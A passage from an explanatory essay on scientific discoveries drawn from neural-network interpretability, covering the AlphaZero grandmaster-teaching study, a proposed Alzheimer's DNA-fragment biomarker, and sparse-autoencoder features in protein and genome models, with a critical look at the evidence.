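Goodfire's other partnerships are further from a confirmed payoff. In September 2026, Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models' training data and code, described how Goodfire had used them to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test fixes. This is outside confirmation that the work took place, but Goodfire was using Ai2's tools rather than Ai2 using Goodfire's. Goodfire is also working with the Mayo Clinic and hopes to find new markers of disease by studying models trained on DNA.

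### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A scientific discovery drawn from a network has to make sense apart from it, so that people can check the discovery against patients, proteins or chess positions. A commercial probe doesn't have to meet this standard, because customers can be satisfied with it even if nobody understands it. Chess is a good first example because AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned by playing against itself, is much stronger than any human.

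Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves, so the researchers could compare a line it preferred with a worse line it had considered. They looked for a vector v such that

v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ

at each step t, where z⁺ₜ is the activations in the better line and z⁻ₜ the activations in the worse one. They preferred vectors with few nonzero entries. Each v is a candidate concept, and the positions that match it best become puzzles.

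They then filtered the candidates twice. The first filter kept concepts that were teachable, meaning another network could learn from a concept's puzzles to choose moves more like AlphaZero's. The second kept concepts that were novel, meaning patterns in AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the concept's vector v more accurately than patterns in human games could. It removed 27% of the concepts that had passed the first. This measures novelty only indirectly, because an unusual vector can still stand for an idea that chess players know well.

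Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, solved puzzles for three or four concepts each. They studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, then solved new ones based on the same concepts. Their scores rose by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
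| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The fourth grandmaster solved one more puzzle than before. Together, the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 52. If each puzzle is treated as independent, the gain is a little over two standard errors, but without the first grandmaster it is about 1.4. The new puzzles may also have been easier. Giving half the players the two sets in the opposite order would have controlled for this.

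An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, not overall chess strength. Schut and colleagues report that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, so the scores may understate what the players learned.

The individual ideas are easier to assess. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. This seemingly wasteful detour weakens Black's king enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. Anyone with a chess engine can check this. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that players already knew about provoking pawn weaknesses, and think the possibly new idea is combining this with the queen sacrifice.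 The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four new ones afterwards.

It is much less clear that finding the concepts inside the network caused the improvement. Strong players already study with engines, and Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan published a book in 2019 about patterns they found in AlphaZero's games. All four grandmasters went through the same procedure, so their improvement could have come from seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's analyses on any subject. A comparison group could study the same number of positions, chosen without the vectors, in which AlphaZero disagrees with strong players. If that group improved just as much on the same new puzzles, the vectors would have added nothing to the teaching.

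### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire also says it has identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. It worked with Prima Mente, a company whose model analyses fragments of DNA circulating in the blood, and the proposed biomarkers are the lengths of those fragments.

This is a good kind of hypothesis to get from a network, because a laboratory can test it without the network by comparing the fragments in people with and without the disease. But a new biomarker may not be useful for diagnosis. Fragment lengths can depend on how a clinic collects and stores blood, so if one clinic supplied most of the patients and another most of the healthy volunteers, a model might learn to distinguish the clinics instead of detecting the disease. A convincing validation would use people from new clinics, with samples handled the same way in both groups and the cutoff for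 a positive result fixed beforehand. It would also compare the test with existing blood tests for Alzheimer's. Until another laboratory has done something like this, the biomarker should count as a candidate.

### Missing labels in proteins and genomes

In 2024, Elana Simon and James Zou of Stanford trained SAEs on ESM-2, a model that learns from protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. In a single layer, they found up to 2,548 features that matched known biological concepts, such as the places where proteins bind other molecules. When such a feature activates on a protein whose database entry lacks the matching label, the entry may be incomplete. Simon and Zou used such cases to suggest additions to protein databases.

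Each suggestion is a small risky prediction, since biologists can check whether the protein really has the proposed part. But they can already fill such gaps automatically by comparing the protein's sequence with families of similar proteins. If a second database already has the label, this confirms that the feature was right, but it also means that the conventional method had already produced the same label. The features would be most valuable where that method finds no match and a laboratory experiment then supports the suggestion.

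In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute, working with Goodfire, similarly reported that a feature in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, activated on viral DNA embedded in bacterial genomes. It also activated on the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store to recognise viruses they have encountered before. Biologists already knew about both kinds of DNA, so this mainly validates the feature. If the feature activates on unlabelled DNA, this suggests a new hypothesis that the DNA came from a virus, which biologists can test by comparing it with the DNA of known viruses.

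### Could a conventional analysis have found the same thing?

A sceptic could object that none of these discoveries needed interpretability, and in principle that is probably true of the Alzheimer's candidate. Cancer researchers had already used DNA fragment lengths to look for tumours, so someone could have tried the same measurement on Alzheimer's patients without training a network.

Almost any simple finding looks easy afterwards, and the network's contribution may be to help researchers decide where to look. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 possible measurements, none of which is related to the disease. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of them will look related by chance. If a network narrows the list to five before anyone tests them on new patients, the expected number of false leads falls to 0.25. That would save a lot of laboratory work, provided any true signals are among the five.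 A conventional statistical method can also shorten the list, however, so the two shortlists should be compared by how many of their signals are confirmed in new patients.

Researchers have compared the commercial tools with alternatives, and the results were mixed. Ordinary fine-tuning matched or beat the SAE probes on Rakuten's task, while Goodfire's reward probes beat Gemma's own grading. The grandmaster study had no such comparison. A test for biomarkers could give one team the patient data and the network, and give another team the same data and the same amount of time to use standard statistics. Each team would submit ten candidates, and a laboratory would test them all on new patients without knowing which team had proposed each one.
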